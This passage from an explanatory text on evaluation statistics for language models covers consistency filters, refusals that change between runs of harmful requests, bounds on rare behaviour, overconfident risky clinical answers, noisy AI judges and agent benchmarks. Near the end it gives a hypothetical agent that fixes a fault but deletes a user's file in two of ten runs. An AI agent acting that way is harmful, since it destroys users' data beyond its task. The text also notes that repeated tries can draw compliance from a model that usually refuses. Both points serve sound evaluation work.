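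|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.3 | 64.5% | 79% | 73% |
| | 0.7 | 63.4% | 62% | 80% |
| | 1.0 | 61.6% | 50% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.3 | 82.6% | 96% | 84% |
| | 0.7 | 82.5% | 91% | 87% |
| | 1.0 | 82.3% | 87% | 88% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.3 | 80.5% | 98% | 81% |
| | 0.7 | 80.5% | 96% | 82% |
| | 1.0 | 80.5% | 94% | 83% |

The larger models repeated their answers far more often. Consistency was almost useless as a filter for Llama-3.3-70B because nearly every answer passed. Raising the temperature made consistency rarer but a better sign that an answer was right.

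Raising the temperature exposed a larger share of repeated errors in Llama-3-8B-Instruct than in Llama-3.3-70B. For the 8B model, consistent wrong answers fell by about two thirds, from 22% of all questions at T = 0.3 to 7% at T = 1.0, while consistent right answers fell by only about a quarter, from 58% to 43%. For the 70B model, consistent wrong answers fell only from 18% to 16%, so most of its repeated errors remained at the higher temperature.

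The pattern reversed for some models on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions with five options. For IBM's Granite 3.1 8B Instruct, consistent right answers fell from 32% of questions at T = 0.3 to 12% at T = 1.0, a drop of more than 60%. Consistent wrong answers fell by only about 40%, from 44% to 26%. The model was right less than half the time on this test, and it may have favored certain answer letters, with the higher temperature disrupting that preference less than it disrupted answers based on knowledge. Evaluators can't assume that a higher temperature will improve the filter.

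Pinhanez and colleagues describe nine matching answers out of ten as "0.99-consistency", which overstates what ten runs can prove. A model that gives its most common answer only 90% of the time would give at least nine matching answers in ten runs on 74% of questions.

### Refusals that change between runs

Evaluators often test safety by sending a model harmful requests once each and counting how many it refuses. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested how much the result depends on the particular run. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters responded to 876 harmful requests at four temperatures, with five runs at each. An AI judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once across the 20 runs for 18% to 28% of the requests.

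The table shows the percentage of requests whose label changed within the five runs at a single temperature:

| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1 | 9.2 | 12.0 | 4.9 |
| 0.3 | 12.7 | 15.4 | 17.6 | 9.9 |
| 0.7 | 17.2 | 20.1 | 18.6 | 11.3 |
| 1 | 23.6 | 22.8 | 18.4 | 12.6 |

Some of these changes come from the judge. If the judge mislabelled 1% of responses at random, about 5% of stable requests would show a change within five runs, and 18% would show one within 20. Larsen attributes at least 9 of the 81 changes for Qwen2.5 at T = 0 to the judge alone. The increase with temperature is harder to explain by judge error, so sampling evidently matters too.

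The changes are also spread unevenly across types of harm. In a closer analysis of Llama 3.1 8B that used a different judge, 89% of the 112 copyright requests did not get the same label in at least 16 of the 20 runs. None of the 15 self-harm requests were that unstable. Reproducing part of a copyrighted text is a borderline case for both the model and the judge, so the overall figures overstate how often a model's responses to plainly dangerous requests change between runs.

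For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the verdict from many runs 98.7% of the time at T = 0 and 90.3% at T = 1. Larsen recommends one run per request at T = 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. That advice suits an evaluator who wants each request's usual label. One run per request is often enough to estimate the average compliance rate, because 876 requests give a standard error of less than one percentage point when the rate is around 6%.

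The most common label across runs can also be the wrong thing to measure. If a model refuses a request in 19 runs out of 20, its most common label is a refusal, but a user who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting it to comply at least once. The all-k measure, which requires all k runs to succeed, is more relevant here, with a refusal counted as a success.

### Estimating rare behaviour

If a behaviour occurs with probability q in each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in K independent runs is 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ. Setting this to 0.95 gives the highest rate that K runs without a sighting leave plausible, roughly 3/K when K is large:

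| Runs | Chance of seeing a behaviour with a 1% rate | Highest plausible rate after no sightings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 95% |
| 10 | 10% | 26% |
| 100 | 63% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 95% | 1.0% |

Ten runs without a harmful response to a dangerous request are weak evidence that a model is safe. A behaviour that appears once in 10,000 runs would almost certainly not appear in a test of 300 runs, but it would appear about 100 times in a service that handled the same request a million times.

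How an evaluator should divide runs between new requests and repeats depends on where the behaviour occurs. If a few unusual requests trigger it nearly every time, the evaluator should try many requests once each. If it appears occasionally on almost any request, repeats work as well as new requests. An evaluator who doesn't know which is the case can start with many different requests and then repeat those that got partial or hesitant refusals.

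### Confident answers that could harm a patient

Accuracy counts all wrong answers alike, though some do far more harm than others. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, took this into account in a test of 34 open models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist marked in advance which wrong options could lead to serious harm, delay or mismanagement. The researchers drew 20 samples per question from most models and computed a confidence score from the entropy H of the answers:

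$$\text{confidence} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln(m+1)}$$

Here m is the number of options, and the extra 1 allows for unusable replies. An answer counted as dangerously overconfident if it was wrong and clinically risky and had a confidence of at least 0.80. With four options and 20 samples, reaching that confidence requires at least 19 matching answers, since an 18 to 2 split scores just under 0.80.

With no supporting material, average confidence was 94.9% on correct answers and 87.8% on high-risk errors. Averages this close don't prove that the score ranks answers badly, but a cut-off of 0.80 would clearly have let many dangerous answers through. The table gives percentages of all questions, averaged over the 34 models:

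| Material supplied with the question | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerously overconfident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5 | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| Retrieved radiology articles | 76.0 | 9.6 | 5.7 |
| Report from a multi-step search | 78.1 | 10.3 | 8.0 |
| Explanation written by a clinician | 94.1 | 2.6 | 1.6 |

The multi-step search was more accurate than simple retrieval but also gave dangerously overconfident answers more often. The clinician knew the correct answers when writing the explanations, so the last row shows an upper limit rather than what a hospital could expect.

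Majority voting improved safety only slightly. In eight of the models, voting at T = 0.7 raised accuracy without supporting material from 79.3% to 80.0% and lowered high-risk errors from 9.4% to 9.1%. The high-risk errors were concentrated in a few questions. On each of the 15 worst, more than half of the 34 models chose a high-risk answer, so asking another model would often have produced one too.

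The exact rates depend on one radiologist's judgement. A second radiologist, who labelled the options independently, agreed on which were high-risk for only 59.8% of them. But the finding that many wrong answers were highly consistent doesn't depend on those labels. Average confidence on all incorrect answers was 86.8%.

### When the judge is also a model

When no program can check an answer, evaluators often use an AI judge. Because the judge is itself a language model, its verdict on the same response can change between runs. Changing the judge adds further variation. Larsen had two judges label the same responses from Llama 3.1 8B. Labels changed on 32% of requests with one judge and 27.3% with the other.

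Random errors by a judge do more than widen the error bar, because they also bias the score. If the judge reverses each verdict with probability e, a true rate q appears as

$$q_{\text{observed}} = q(1-e) + (1-q)e$$

If the judge mislabels 5% of both correct and incorrect answers (e = 0.05), a true success rate of 60% is measured as 59%, which is a small difference. But a true failure rate of 1% is measured as 5.9%, so most of the reported failures are the judge's mistakes. More runs of the tested model don't correct this, because the estimate converges on 5.9% rather than 1%.

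Rerunning the judge helps if its errors are independent. A majority of three verdicts would be wrong 0.7% of the time, and the observed failure rate would fall to 1.7%. But a judge can also make the same error on every run, such as mistaking a polite refusal with some general advice for compliance, and rerunning it would not correct that. Human labels on a sample of responses can reveal both kinds of error and give an estimate of the judge's error rate e, from which the evaluator can work back to the true failure rate q.

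When a judge's errors are few and random, collecting a new run and judging it once is usually better than judging an old run twice, because the new run helps average out variation in both the model and the judge. Judging an old run again can be better when each run takes a lot of time or compute, as with an agent that works for hours.

Ordinary error bars leave out much of this uncertainty. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. To correct an error bar that is 50% too small, an evaluator would have to double it.

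### Agents that take different routes

An agent is a model that takes actions, such as editing files or running commands, and each action changes its next input. A small early difference can therefore lead two runs through different sequences of actions, even if both end with the same result. The runs are independent only if the evaluator restores the files, accounts and the rest of the environment to the same starting state before each run.

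Most agent tests score only the final result, so the formulas above apply unchanged. Wang found that for many benchmarks the standard error of the difference between two models is close to √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is their approximate success rate and n is the number of tasks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a bug in real software. At a success rate of 70%, one attempt per task gives a standard error of about 2 points, so two agents need to differ by about 4 points before the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. With 100 tasks and a success rate of 50%, they need to differ by about 10 points.

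Repeats can help greatly when the agents are closely related. Wang used SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that started from the same model. The standard error due to the choice of tasks was about a sixth of that due to variation between attempts. With one attempt per task, the difference was 1.7 standard errors, which is weak evidence. Averaging over five successive versions from each training run, as a stand-in for repeated attempts, raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors, close to the 3.6 expected from the one-to-six ratio.

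A score based on final results can miss important differences in behaviour. Suppose an agent fixes a fault in all ten runs but also deletes a user's file in two of them. Scored on the fix alone, its success rate is 100% and the runs agree perfectly. If the evaluator counts a run as successful only when it also leaves other files alone, the success rate is 80%, and the estimated chance that five runs all succeed is 56/252, or 22%. To detect such differences, the evaluator has to record what the agent did in each run and decide in advance which actions count as failures.
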